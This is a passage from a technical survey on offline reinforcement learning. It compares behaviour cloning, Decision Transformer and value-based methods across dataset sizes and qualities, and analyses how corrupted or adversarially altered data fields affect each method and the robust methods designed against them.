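| Agarwal and colleagues | Whole trajectories, 50 million to 500,000 transitions | Q-learning | Little loss at 10%, collapse at 1% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1 million to 10,000 transitions | Offline methods, including TSRL | Large losses for existing methods, smaller for TSRL |
| Park and colleagues | Random transitions, down to 1% | TD3+BC with and without pretraining | Pretrained on 10% beat ordinary on 100% |
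| Lei and colleagues | Random examples with improved actions | BC | About 90% of full performance with 1% to 5% |
| Ballentine and colleagues | 1,000 to 25 trajectories | BC and BPPO | Both much worse, BPPO ahead at both sizes |

A much larger comparison uses small datasets but does not vary their size. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, collected 100,000 states for each Atari game and tuned five methods on each dataset. Across the 52 datasets they kept for analysis, BC trained only on the highest-scoring trajectories came first, ordinary BC second and CQL third, far ahead of BCQ.

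This is the opposite of what Agarwal and colleagues found with 50 million transitions, where BC did poorly, but the datasets also differ in who produced them, so size may not be the reason. The training budgets may also have mattered. Omi and colleagues gave BC 50 passes through the data and the value-based methods 250,000 updates, which would be 640 passes at 256 transitions per update. They had chosen these budgets on four continuous-control datasets, and they scored the final version of each policy, so any late decline from overfitting would lower the value-based methods' scores.

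Omi and colleagues also trained a model to predict which methods would do best on 57 continuous-control datasets. The most informative features were the source of the demonstrations and the average episode length, while dataset size contributed relatively little. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing between BC and value learning. However, because the datasets differ in many ways at once, this result doesn't rule out that shrinking any one of them would change the ranking of methods.

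## When does imitation beat value learning on clean data, and when does it lose?

Unlike BC, TD methods use rewards and bootstrap. When a TD method does worse than BC on clean data, the rewards may have held too little information to improve on imitation, or bootstrapping may have kept the method from using the information they held. Methods that use rewards without bootstrapping help to tell these explanations apart. If one of them does well where TD fails, the rewards were usable, and bootstrapping is the more likely cause.

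### Imitation that uses returns

Filtered BC drops the trajectories with low returns and clones the rest. A method of this kind came first on Omi and colleagues' small Atari datasets.

Decision Transformer (DT), which Lili Chen and colleagues published in 2021, keeps every trajectory and gives the policy an extra input, the return-to-go. This is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the trajectory:

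R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

A transformer learns to predict the recorded action from the last few returns-to-go, states and actions. Its labels stay fixed throughout training, as in BC. To run the policy, the user sets a target return for the first step and subtracts each reward as it arrives. This method is a form of return-conditioned supervised learning.

In the robot example, the first trip collected 4 points and the second 5, so without discounting the return-to-go at the start is 4 for "short" and 5 for "long". At the junction it is 0 for "left" and 5 for "right". With a target of 5, DT takes the long corridor and turns right. With a target of 4, it takes the short corridor and collects 4 points, which reduces the target to 0, so it turns left. The best route is worth 9, but no recorded trip had a return-to-go of 9 at the start, so the network would have to extrapolate. Filtered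 BC has a similar limit, because it can only copy the better of the two trips.

### Human and machine-generated demonstrations

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared BC, CQL and DT on Robomimic and D4RL, using five random seeds per result. CQL was the only value-learning method they tested, so their results may not hold for newer value-learning methods. The table gives average success rates on three Robomimic tasks (Lift, Can and Square) for five of their eight human datasets.

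| Who gave the demonstrations | Average steps | BC | DT | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled operator | 105 | 91.3% | 83.1% | 45.6% |
| Better operators | 133 | 80.2% | 53.5% | 36.5% |
| Okay operators | 180 | 65.1% | 54.2% | 29.8% |
| Better, okay and worse operators | 194 | 79.6% | 72.2% | 26.5% |
| Worse operators | 269 | 59.5% | 52.4% | 5.8% |

BC beat CQL on all eight. Between the first row and the last, BC's success rate fell by about a third and CQL's by almost nine tenths. Bhargava and colleagues suggest one possible reason for CQL's poor results: the only reward comes at the end, so CQL has to pass it back through more steps when the demonstrations are longer. However, the less skilled operators' demonstrations were both longer and worse, so length and quality change together.

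The control experiment doesn't help much with these datasets because the demonstrations all succeed and have the same return, so the return-to-go cannot separate good behaviour from bad. When Bhargava and colleagues removed that input from DT, its success rate on Square with the skilled operator's data was 52%, against 53% with it. DT was effectively doing behaviour cloning with a different network. Its lead over CQL therefore confirms that imitation works on these data, but is little evidence about whether the rewards were usable.

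Robomimic's machine-generated datasets make a better test, because they mix successes and failures from an agent at different stages of training.

| Task and reward | BC | Transformer without returns | DT | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, reward on success only | 65.3% | 77.9% | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| Can, reward on success only | 64.7% | 48.7% | 92.8% | 1.3% |
| Can, reward at every step | 64.0% | 44.0% | 82.4% | 0% |

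On Can, conditioning on returns nearly doubled the transformer's success rate, so the rewards held useful information, yet CQL failed almost completely. This is the study's clearest evidence against bootstrapping, though CQL also differs from DT in its network, its penalty and how it trains its policy. Delayed rewards can't fully explain CQL's failure, since it did no better with a reward at every step.

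### When the rewards move to the end

The ranking was the opposite on D4RL's locomotion data. Bhargava and colleagues trained CQL and DT on the original rewards, then on copies of the data that moved each trajectory's total reward to its last step. The states and actions were identical, so BC's scores could not change. The table shows normalised scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

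| Dataset | BC | CQL, original rewards | CQL, reward at the end | DT, original rewards | DT, reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 53.9 | 67.1 | 43.9 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| Medium-replay | 14.6 | 78.4 | 49.0 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| Medium-expert | 47.7 | 105.4 | 29.4 | 103.6 | 103.2 |
| Average | 38.7 | 83.6 | 40.8 | 77.5 | 76.6 |

With the original rewards, CQL scored more than twice as much as BC on average. Moving the rewards cut CQL's average to about BC's level. BC then beat CQL on medium and medium-expert data but scored far lower on medium-replay, where most of the recorded behaviour is poor.

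DT's results barely changed, which suggests that the moved rewards were still usable. But the change was unfair to TD, partly because the rewards had to propagate back over more steps. It also broke the Markov assumption that TD relies on, because the final reward now depended on the whole trajectory. Suppose the short corridor in the robot example paid 6 points instead of 4. Moving each trip's total to its last step would credit those 6 points to turning left at the junction, while turning right would still earn 5. TD would then choose left, where the robot really collects nothing. DT and filtered BC only need each trip's total, which stays the same when the rewards are moved.

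Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add results from Maze2D, where the sparse rewards are part of the task. CQL scored 19.9 there and DT scored 6.7. With dense rewards, they scored 49.6 and 27.9. Stitching helps in mazes, which favours TD. In a small AntMaze, where a four-legged robot is steered through a maze, CQL scored 71, DT 67 and BC 15.

### Filtered BC against Decision Transformer

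Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether DT's success with sparse rewards needed a transformer. They repeated the set-up using filtered BC with a small standard network. For the altered D4RL data, they kept the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns. For Robomimic's machine-generated data, they kept only the successful trajectories (244 of 1,500 for Lift and 716 of 3,900 for Can).

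| Data | BC | CQL | DT | Filtered BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, reward at the end (normalised score) | 38.7 | 40.8 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Robomimic, reward on success only (success rate) | 45% | 30% | 86% | 89% |

Filtered BC scored higher than DT on seven of the nine D4RL datasets and both Robomimic tasks. Its average lead was smaller than the variation between seeds, so it is safer to say that it matched DT. It had about half as many parameters as DT and took about a third of DT's training time.

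Omori and colleagues explain the similarity through the return-to-go. When the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step of a trajectory, so it only labels the trajectory as good or bad. DT then learns roughly the policy that filtering would have produced. The comparison makes filtered BC a stronger control, because this simple method recovered most of the benefit of the rewards. Still, CQL with the original D4RL rewards scored 83.6, more than filtered BC, so value learning was competitive when it had rewards in the form it needs.

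Filtering discards data, which matters most when the dataset is small, and it can keep trajectories that succeeded by luck. If the short corridor is blocked half the time, filtering keeps the trips where it was open, and the clone learns to take it as though it were always open.

### Small amounts of good data, and added random behaviour

Bhargava and colleagues also sorted the D4RL trajectories by return and trained each method on the best or worst part, with the original rewards. CQL reached its highest score with about the best 5% of a dataset, whereas DT needed about 20% and BC did best with 20% to 40%. For medium-replay data, 5% is about 5,000 to 10,000 transitions. This is evidence against a general rule that value learning needs more data than imitation, but the experiment changes data quality along with size because it kept the best trajectories. On medium-replay data, CQL's score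 fell as the share of data used grew from 20% to 80% and included worse trajectories.

When the rewards were moved to the end of each trajectory, CQL lost this advantage. It did not exceed BC on medium-expert data, and it learned better from the worst 10% of trajectories than from the best 10%. Bhargava and colleagues attribute the latter result to the wider range of returns among the worst trajectories, which fits the earlier argument that learning a Q-function requires contrast in the data.

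Another test doubled the data by adding random behaviour. BC suffered most overall, since it copies random actions as faithfully as good ones, while CQL and DT lost less than 10% on average. But on the skilled operator's data, CQL's success rate fell almost to zero on Lift and almost doubled on Can. Random behaviour adds failures for the Q-function to learn from, which could explain the gain on Can but not the collapse on Lift.

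BC can also do worse than value learning on expert data. Bhargava and colleagues recorded 3.7 million transitions from a well-trained agent controlling a simulated humanoid, whose state consists of 376 numbers. CQL scored 63.7 on these data and BC scored 24.2.

### How strong was the clone?

The size of BC's deficit depends partly on the clone's policy network. In the D4RL experiments, Bhargava and colleagues used about 77,000 parameters for BC and 1.1 million for CQL, and a larger or more flexible clone may do better. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that on Hopper medium data, an ordinary clone scored 52.9, a clone with a diffusion model scored 65.3, and a clone with a consistency model, which takes less compute to train, scored 71.7. TD3+BC scored 59.3 on the same data, so it beat the ordinary clone but lost to the other two, which did not use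 rewards.

Cloning human demonstrations seems to need even more care. Park and Levine found that policies cloned from human-like demonstrations kept improving as networks grew to about half a billion parameters, even on simple tasks with exact object positions as inputs. Networks for D4RL and OGBench typically have about half a million. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely despite unlimited fresh data, while those that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. One suggested reason is that a person's next movement depends on a plan that can't be inferred from the current state. A comparison that gives BC a small network and single actions may therefore understate how well imitation can perform.

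### What theory predicts for expert data

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, derived bounds that show how data quality and dataset size interact. They assume a finite number of states and a return of at most 1 on any trajectory, as in tasks that simply succeed or fail. The bounds use these quantities:

- S is the number of states and N the number of transitions.
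- H = 1 / (1 − γ) is the effective horizon.
- C\* measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is the smallest number such that the best policy's share of visits to any state-action pair is at most C\* times that pair's share of the data.
- ι stands for logarithmic factors.

Data from the best policy itself have C\* = 1. If useless transitions replace 1% of them, C\* rises to 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. Up to constant factors, the shortfalls from the best policy's return are

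BC: (C\* − 1)H / 2 + SHι / N

conservative offline learning: √(C\*SHι / N) + C\*SHι / N

The conservative algorithm subtracts a count-based penalty from each reward, much like the b/√n rule in the previous section. BC's first term is the loss from copying an imperfect demonstrator, which more data does not reduce. Its second term covers states missing from the dataset. Both terms for conservative learning shrink to zero as N grows, but the first shrinks only as 1/√N.

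Kumar, Hong and colleagues do not print the crossing point, but it follows from the two bounds. Write x for SHι / N. Conservative learning has the lower bound when

√(C\*x) < (C\* − 1)(H/2 − x)

If C\* = 1, the right side is zero, so BC has the lower bound at every dataset size. If C\* is greater than 1 and x is small compared with H/2, the bounds cross at about

N = 4C\*Sι / ((C\* − 1)²H)

The table uses 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 (so H = 100) and ι = 1.

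| C\* | Dataset size at which the bounds cross | Value of both bounds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | – |
| 1.001 | about 40 million | 0.05 |
| 1.003 | about 4.5 million | 0.17 |
| 1.01 | about 400,000 | 0.75 |

For near-expert data, BC has the lower bound on small datasets and value learning does on large ones. Having ten times fewer bad transitions makes the dataset size at which the bounds cross a hundred times larger. With much worse data, the formula puts the crossing at such a small N that both bounds exceed 1, the largest possible loss, so the crossing is uninformative. At C\* = 1.1, for example, BC's bound never falls below 5, while the conservative method's bound drops below 1 at about 290,000 transitions and keeps falling.

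These sizes are rough because the bounds omit constant factors. A lower upper bound does not prove a smaller loss, since either method may do much better than its bound. The case for BC is strongest at C\* = 1, where Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that every method loses at least about SH/N on some task. BC achieves that up to logarithmic factors, so no method can improve much on its worst case. The theory assumes a table of states, so it leaves out the errors that networks make when they generalise.

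### Critical states and noisy experts

Kumar, Hong and colleagues also looked for conditions under which value learning should beat BC with near-expert data. One is that few states are critical, meaning that they require precise actions. A robot crossing a wide hall can move in many directions and still reach the exit, but at a narrow doorway it has to steer precisely. In the hall, value learning can use rewards to find which actions are good enough, whereas BC copies whatever mixture of actions the demonstrator used. The researchers prove that if critical states make up at most 1/H of any policy's visits, a policy-constraint method can do at least as well as BC. The proof requires every state-action pair to appear some minimum number of times in the data, which small datasets may not satisfy.

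The other condition concerns noisy demonstrators, who sometimes stray from the best route and return to it. A clone of a perfect expert may never learn how to recover. If the noisy data cover the states that the best policy often visits, the conservative method's loss grows with √H instead of H, where H is the horizon. The headline bound is of order √H, which exceeds the maximum return of 1, so it shows how the loss scales with the horizon but doesn't guarantee a good policy.

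The experiments support the argument about noise more strongly. On three simulated robot-arm tasks that reward only success, CQL trained on noisy expert data succeeded in 86% to 92% of attempts, while BC trained on an equal amount of clean expert data succeeded in 15% to 33%. The noisy data came from scripts that sometimes failed.

On expert data, BC beat CQL with its default settings on nine of eleven tasks, lost on one and tied on one. Kumar, Hong and colleagues then tuned CQL without running it in the environment. Where its Q-values became extremely negative, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. Where the values stayed stable, they used a different regulariser to increase the network's effective capacity. The tuned version beat BC on eight tasks, lost on two and tied on one, although some of these leads were within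 the noise of three seeds. The comparison favoured BC because it used BC's best checkpoint. So when untuned CQL loses to BC, that is only weak evidence that value learning must lose on that dataset.

### Is the Q-function or the policy at fault?

A TD method can also lose because it makes poor use of a good Q-function. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this with methods that learn the Q-function before the policy, so the policy cannot affect the values. Across 15,488 training runs, they varied the amount of data for the Q-function and for the policy separately. They obtained a policy from each Q-function in three ways: weighted imitation, as in IQL; a constrained actor, much as in TD3+BC; and sampled selection, which draws several actions from a behaviour-cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

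The table shows some of their results with IQL's Q-functions, averaged over all the data sizes.

| Task | Weighted imitation | Constrained actor | Sampled selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, data from exploring agents | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, data from exploring agents | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Large AntMaze, with goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, D4RL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
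| Robot arm, from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The constrained actor did about as well as weighted imitation, or better, in 15 of the 16 settings tested. The extraction method often mattered more than the value-learning method. The main exception was a large AntMaze without goal inputs, where the Q-function had to learn from rare rewards over long, poor trajectories.

Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted imitation is weak. It can only produce actions that lie between recorded ones, so it can't move beyond them even if the Q-value keeps rising. It also learns from few transitions when the weights are uneven, because one transition with weight e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 with weight e². With 100,000 transitions and strong weighting, the policy overfitted badly. Finally, every weight is positive, so a flexible network that sees each state only once can memorise all the recorded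 actions, good and bad, and end up close to plain BC. In each case, a useful Q-function gives little or no improvement over imitation.

This doesn't rule out bootstrapping as a cause of CQL's failures, because Park and colleagues left out methods like CQL, whose policies feed back into the targets and can amplify extrapolation error. They also tuned the extraction settings separately for each combination of data sizes, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do.

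Later work does not agree on the best extraction method. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) compared methods for robots that collect new data in batches between rounds of training. Choosing among actions from a separate policy clearly beat training an actor to maximise Q, probably because errors in the Q-function misled the actor when new and varied data arrived. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends training the policy by imitation alone and using the Q-function only to choose among its proposals. In the robot example, a good clone would never propose the locked door, so the door's false value could not affect the choice. The drawback is that the Q-function cannot choose a good action that the clone never proposes, which limits performance.

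### Unfamiliar states

The other weakness that Park and colleagues identified, choosing poor actions in unfamiliar states, affects BC as well. They trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks, let it continue learning online, and measured how far its actions were from those of a near-optimal policy. During online training, the distance often did not change on states from the dataset, but it fell on states that the policy itself reached. The distance on those states was the best predictor of performance. Apparently, offline training had done about as well as it could on familiar states, and the remaining problem was drift into unfamiliar ones, which also makes a BC policy's errors accumulate.

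If so, broader data should help value learning even when the extra behaviour is worse. Park and colleagues tested this by adding different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while recording data. IQL generally did better with the noisier data, consistent with the noisy-expert results above. Keeping only clean, successful demonstrations may therefore hurt value learning even though it helps imitation.

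They also proposed a small correction at run time. After the policy chooses an action, the method moves it slightly in the direction that raises the Q-value:

a ← a + β × ∇Q(s, a)

This improved results on many of the eight tasks without retraining, which is further evidence that the Q-functions held information the policies had not used. But it relies on Q-values near unrecorded actions, so it would be risky where those values are wrong.

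### Newer benchmarks

D4RL no longer separates good methods well. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes its standard tasks as saturated since 2024 and uses OGBench, which is generally harder. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) points out that demonstrations in benchmarks of human-operated robots solve the target task directly, while OGBench's data serve no particular task. There is no reason to expect plain imitation of such data to produce the behaviour that the test requires.

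Imitation can still use these data if the policy receives a goal as an extra input. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which training uses a state reached later in the trajectory as the goal for earlier actions. This resembles DT, but with a goal instead of a return, and it has the same difficulty joining trajectories.

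Jeon and Lee compared many methods on five of OGBench's hardest long tasks. The table shows success rates, with a flow-model clone representing BC.

| Task | Clone | IQL | One-step TD | n-step TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0% | 3% | 3% | 78% |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 0% | 20% | 19% | 92% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 0% | 17% | 13% | 53% |
| Moving four cubes | 1% | 41% | 20% | 21% |
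| Moving eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | 16% | 11% | 49% |

Even weak value learning beat imitation on four of the five tasks. The n-step method, which has a shorter chain of backups, gained most. The clone had no way to combine pieces of behaviour that the dataset did not contain in the right order. Its policy network was flexible, so a weak network is an unlikely reason for its failure.

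These datasets contain 100 million transitions for the four-cube task and a billion for the others, so the results are not direct evidence about small sets of successful demonstrations like those Dodeja and colleagues used.

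## What does corruption of each part of the data do to each method?

The comparisons so far used accurate records, even where the recorded behaviour was poor. In corrupted data, the records themselves are wrong because a sensor drifted, a logging program mixed up two entries, or someone tampered with the file. The damage depends on which of the four fields is wrong, because BC uses only two of them, while TD uses all four.

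Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, corrupted D4RL's locomotion datasets one field at a time. They picked 30% of the transitions at random and changed that field in one of two ways.

| Field | Random version | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| State | Shift each number by up to one standard deviation | The shift, within the same limits, that most lowers a trained agent's Q-value |
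| Action | The same | The same |
| Reward | Replace with a random number between −30 and 30 | Reverse the sign |
| Next state | Shift each number by up to one standard deviation | The shift that makes the next state look worst |

The adversarial shifts rely on an agent already trained on the clean data, so they resemble a well-informed attack more than sensor faults.

### Wrong rewards

BC's loss does not contain the reward, so reward errors cannot change the cloned policy. In TD, a reward that is 5 too high raises the target for its transition by 5 and can raise the target for the previous transition by 5γ.

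Reward errors partly cancel when they are scattered at random, but not when they fall mostly on one action. If an attacker flips the sign of a random 30% of the rewards, an action with true reward r has an average recorded reward of 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. Replacing 30% of them with random numbers that average zero gives 0.7r. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so in both cases the only harm comes from the added noise. For random numbers between −30 and 30, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.5 per record, or 0.95 when a network averages over a hundred similar records.

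### Wrong next states

BC ignores this field too. In TD, a wrong next state replaces the largest part of the target.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 100. With γ = 0.99, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The dataset contains ten similar transitions, but three have a wrong next state for which the value network outputs 300, so their target is 1 + 0.99 × 300 = 298. The squared loss is smallest at the average of the ten targets, (7 × 100 + 3 × 298) / 10 = 159.4. The median is still 100, and the corruption doesn't change BC's action labels.

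A wrong next state can do much more damage than a wrong reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a wrong reward within that range changes a target by at most 1, while a wrong next state can change it by up to 99.

On clean data, every next state in a TD target is one that the agent really reached. Random shifts to those states can produce body positions that no movement would lead to, and the value network then has to extrapolate. Methods such as IQL avoid unrecorded actions, but they still have to estimate values for these impossible states.

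### Wrong actions

In behaviour cloning (BC), a wrong action is a wrong label. If the cloned policy minimises squared error, random errors average out over many similar records, but adversarial errors do not. For example, if 30% of the labels in some region move by one standard deviation in the same direction, the average label moves by 0.3 standard deviations. In the HalfCheetah tests by Yang and colleagues, BC scored 36.2 with random action errors and 14.0 with adversarial ones.

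In TD learning, a wrongly recorded action credits an outcome to an action the agent did not take. Suppose the robot's right turn at the junction is recorded as a left turn. The data then contain two left turns, one earning 0 and one earning 5, and no right turn. The clone always turns left, and its average return falls from 4.14 to 2. Q-learning restricted to recorded actions values "left" at 2.5 and "short" at 4 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 6.25. The robot therefore takes the short corridor and turns left, and its return falls from 8.5 to 4. Q-learning loses more than BC here but still earns a higher return, because the reward recorded for the short corridor is correct.

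Weighted imitation can increase the harm from a false action label. The weight reflects the outcome of the true action, so the better that action was, the more strongly the policy copies the false one.

### Wrong states

When a recorded state is wrong, behaviour cloning learns a suitable action for the wrong situation. Small random errors make nearby states harder to tell apart, which matters most where those states need different actions. TD learning makes the same mistake with values, assigning an outcome to a state where it did not occur.

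TD also has a problem that BC lacks, because the dataset usually stores each state twice, as the next state of one transition and as the state of the following one. If only the second copy is corrupted, the earlier transition's target still uses a value at the true state, but the network has been trained on the recorded action's value at the corrupted state. The target then depends on how well the network generalises from the corrupted state to the true one.

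| Wrong field | Effect on BC | Effect on TD |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | None | Wrong target; scattered errors partly cancel |
| Next state | None | Wrong target, often by much more than a reward error |
| Action | Wrong label | Outcome credited to the wrong action, which the policy may then copy |
| State | Action learned for the wrong state | Value learned for the wrong state, and a broken link to the previous transition |

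### Heavy-tailed targets

Yang and colleagues found that IQL withstood corrupted states, actions and rewards better than other value-based methods, but performed badly when next states were corrupted. To find out why, they trained IQL for 3 million steps on Hopper and collected 2,048 of its Q-targets. Reward corruption hardly changed their distribution, but next-state corruption gave it heavy tails, meaning that extreme targets were far more common than in a normal distribution.

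The size of the errors probably explains the difference. Hopper's reference expert earns about 3.2 points per step, so with γ = 0.99 its values are around 320. A false reward of 30 is less than a tenth of that.

They measured heavy tails by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 99 targets agree and one is wrong, the kurtosis is about 98. Higher kurtosis generally went with lower returns in their tests. This is only a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because the squared loss gives one error of 200 the same weight as 10,000 errors of 2.

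IQL's usual implementation adds a second problem when next states are corrupted. It trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with corrupted next states, this drove the values steadily downwards until they became hugely negative, and removing one network improved performance. Under most other kinds of corruption, removing it made performance worse.

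Underestimates can build up through repeated backups, just as the overestimates did earlier. The lower of two estimates averages 0.56σ below their mean, and with γ = 0.99 and a constant σ, repeated backups turn that into a shortfall of about 56σ. If σ grows in proportion to the shortfall, the shortfall may grow without limit. Each backup multiplies it by 0.99 × (1 + 0.56k), where k is the ratio of σ to the shortfall, and this factor exceeds 1 when k is above about 0.018. The calculation leaves out IQL's expectile, which pushes values up, so real values may not diverge this easily.

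### Robust IQL

Yang and colleagues made three changes to IQL and called the result Robust IQL (RIQL).

RIQL's simplest change is to normalise the states. It subtracts the mean from each feature and divides by the standard deviation, both computed over all recorded states and next states. Earlier work had found little benefit from this on clean data, but it helped IQL in most of the corrupted settings, probably because it stops features with large values from dominating.

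RIQL also replaces the squared loss for Q with the Huber loss. For an error x and a threshold δ, this is

x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Beyond the threshold δ, the Huber loss grows linearly, so a very wrong target has no more influence on the estimate than a moderately wrong one. In the example with ten targets, the Huber loss with δ = 1 is smallest at about 100.4, compared with 159.4 for the squared loss.

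The Huber loss works only while most of the similar targets are right. If six of the ten were wrong, the estimate would be about 297. The loss also treats a rare but real outcome like an error. If the action truly led to the better state three times in ten, the correct value would be 159.4, and 100.4 would be far too low. This problem does not appear in tests on D4RL's locomotion simulators because they are deterministic.

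Yang and colleagues prove that the Huber loss recovers the right values as the dataset grows, even with heavy tails, provided the errors in the targets average zero. In the example they average +59.4, so the proof would not apply.

RIQL's third change is to train several Q-networks and use a chosen quantile of their estimates instead of the lower of two. With five networks, the lowest estimate averages 1.16σ below the mean, the second lowest averages 0.50σ below, and the median equals the mean on average. Choosing a higher quantile therefore gives a milder penalty. For Hopper with corrupted next states, the chosen quantile was the median, which removes the penalty.

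The quantile still lowers the values of corrupted records in other settings. With scattered random noise, the networks disagreed more about corrupted records than clean ones, so the penalty was larger for the corrupted ones. The penalty helps little against a consistent false record, like the robot's left turn that led back to the start.

When the researchers corrupted all four fields at once and removed each of RIQL's changes in turn, performance fell every time, and it fell most without the Huber loss. RIQL's settings can be hard to choose in practice. The researchers tried 24 combinations of ensemble size, quantile and δ, and used different ones depending on the task and the corrupted field, but an engineer with a faulty dataset may not know which field is wrong.

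### Weighting records by uncertainty

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the squared loss but gives some records less weight. Its method, uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG), adds these weights to MSG, the ensemble method in which each network computes its own target. If the standard deviation of ten networks' Q-values at a record's state and action is above 1, UWMSG divides that record's squared error by the standard deviation.

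The weights are used because corruption does the most damage where data are sparse. A false record changes the estimate only a little when there are many similar records, but it can determine the estimate by itself when there are none.

However, the weight depends on the state and action, not directly on the target. The ten similar transitions in the example would all get about the same weight, so their average would stay near 159. UWMSG would also give less weight to a rare good action, such as a single right turn among a hundred trips, if the networks disagreed about it. In tests with corrupted rewards and next states, its average return was about twice MSG's. Ye and colleagues did not test BC, or corrupt the states and actions separately.

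*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to all four fields. Its method, TRACER, learns a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single value. High entropy in that distribution is taken as a sign that the record may be corrupted, and TRACER reduces that record's influence on the loss.

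### How fast the loss grows

The first Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse IQL does when it trains on corrupted data instead of clean data:

loss ≤ imitation errors + [ 2R / (1 − γ)² ] × √( Mζ / N )

R is the largest possible reward and N is the number of transitions. The imitation errors are supervised learning errors, which usually shrink as N grows. ζ adds up the damage over all records. Each record contributes twice the largest change that a false reward or next state could make to the target, plus the logarithm of the largest factor by which corruption changes the probability of any action in that state. If each wrong record does about the same damage, ζ / N is proportional to the share of wrong records, so the bound on the loss grows as the square root of that share and doubles when there are four times as many wrong records.

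The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Neither the policy that IQL would imitate on clean data nor the one it imitates on corrupted data visits any state-action pair more than M times as often as the corresponding dataset contains it.
- IQL has already learned the optimal value function.
- The weighting strength β is 1, although the proof extends to other constants.

The assumption about the value function matters most because it leaves out bootstrapping, the step through which wrong next states corrupt the values. The theorem therefore explains why weighted imitation is fairly robust once the values are right. The researchers justify the assumption by showing that a Huber loss could recover the optimal values with unlimited data, but plain IQL uses the squared loss.

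The constants are also large. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the square root is 20,000R, while the largest possible return is 100R, so the bound is informative only if Mζ / N is below 0.000025.

An experiment gives limited support to the emphasis on the policy step. With 10% corruption in each field, weakening or removing IQL's expectile reduced its performance somewhat. Replacing its weighted imitation with an actor that maximised Q reduced performance almost to zero, well below BC. That actor had no constraint keeping it near the data, so extrapolation error could have made it fail on clean data too.

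### What no method can avoid

Suppose an adversary can replace a share ε of the transitions in a dataset with anything. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, the expected return of any method's policy falls short of the best policy's by at least a constant times dHε. Here H is the number of steps in the task, and d is the number of features that describe a state-action pair, or the number of such pairs in the tabular case. The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and more data do not lower it.

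For example, suppose a table has 100 state-action pairs, rewards are 0 or 1, and an adversary can alter a fraction ε = 0.001 of the records. At least one pair makes up no more than 1% of the data, so the adversary can use the whole budget to alter a tenth of that pair's records and raise the pair's average reward by 0.1. If another pair's reward lies halfway between the rare pair's true and recorded averages, the data look the same whether the rare pair is really better or worse by 0.05. Whichever pair a method prefers, it can lose 0.05 per step, or 5 over a task of 100 steps.

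In offline RL, the unavoidable error grows with the number of features, unlike in ordinary supervised learning. Each state-action pair is like a small estimation problem of its own, and the adversary can concentrate the corruption on the weakest one. The bound also applies to BC, which ignores rewards. Corrupting the rewards therefore can't change its policy, but BC also can't use accurate rewards to improve.

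Zhang and colleagues also give methods that come close to the limit. If the data cover every direction in the feature space, the loss from corruption grows in proportion to ε, and the method doesn't need ε as an input. If the data cover only a good policy, their bound on the loss grows with √ε, and the method needs ε to set its penalty. With 1% corruption, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1.

They prove that this need to know ε is unavoidable without full coverage. Suppose a dataset records presses of two buttons. Button A accounts for 10% of the records, all with a reward of 1. Button B accounts for the rest, and its rewards average 0.5. Either the data are clean, or A's true reward is always 0 and an adversary changed all of its records. The table shows the average loss per press.

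| | Chooses the best recorded average | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Data are clean | 0 | 0.45 |
| An adversary changed A's records | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Any method that finds the best button on clean data has to choose A, so it loses 0.5 if the data are corrupt. An online agent could press A a few times to find out whether they are.

Ye and colleagues obtain a loss proportional to the total corruption divided by the number of trajectories, and show that this is the best possible rate for linear problems. Their method needs the total corruption as an input and data that cover the feature space well. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* reaches a similar rate by learning a model of the environment, and also requires broad coverage.

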